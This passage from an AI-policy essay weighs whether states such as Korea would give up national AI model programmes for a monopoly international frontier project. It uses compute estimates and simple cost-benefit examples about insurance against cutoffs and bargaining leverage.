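A project that wanted to remain the only frontier developer might have to ask other states to give up programmes they already have. Korea's would be among the first. Korea's A.X K1 model uses 33 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10^24, calculations. That is about twice the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for everyone outside their international laboratory.

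The offer would have to match the state's motives. A country that wants AI in its own language might be content with the right to adapt a shared model, and a country concerned about data might be content with a copy hosted within its borders. A government pursuing industrial policy would want contracts and profits for its own companies. Korea, which cites national security, would probably also ask for the project's best tools for defending computer networks. No technical arrangement would replace the prestige of a national programme, although a seat on the project's board might help.

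Insurance is the motive a project could address most directly. If the chance of a cutoff is 10% a year, Ruritania's national model saves an expected 36 × 0.10 = 3.6 a year and costs 3, so Ruritania should keep building it. If a vote on cutoffs or a locally hosted model with a permanent key reduced the chance to 2%, the expected saving would fall to 0.72, and Ruritania should stop. A lower price for metered access would not change this result. CNAS similarly advises Washington to make access more predictable, transparent and reliable, because no country will accept full reliance on American technology.

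States would also have to trust the offer. Lawfare reports that the day after the June order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it. A monopoly project would have no such competitor, but governments would remember why the advertisement had worked.

### Whether a weak national model helps in bargaining

A national model can be useful in negotiations even if nobody uses it. Suppose the project's service is worth 10 a month to Ruritania, and Ruritania's best alternative is worth 3. A monopoly could charge up to 7 a month before Ruritania would rather use the alternative. If a national model raised the value of the alternative to 5, the most the project could charge would fall to 5, saving Ruritania up to 24 a year. A programme that cost 3 a year would then be a bargain. This works only if the national model is better than anything Ruritania can download.

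A weaker model can still be useful by showing that a country has the engineers and machines to improve it. Having them shortens the time the country needs to replace a lost supply. The model may also give the project a reason to pay the country to stop developing its own AI, much as the ozone treaty's donors offered more money to bring in India and China. Korea is better placed than Ruritania to strike such a deal because it has a chip industry and several capable developers, but the project's government might respond to either country by withholding chips.

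The project would also have a safety reason to make such a deal. If a national model approached the frontier, thieves would have another set of weights to steal, and the state that owned the model might publish them. Most of today's national models add little danger, because better ones are already public.

A national model can also leave a country worse off if the government makes people use it. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), expects Korean companies and public bodies to stop using the contest's models once a frontier-level model is available. If Ruritania forced its hospitals to use a model worth 6 while the project offered one worth 10 at a price of 1, they would lose 3 a month, or 36 a year, which is as much as the national model would save them in a year-long cutoff.
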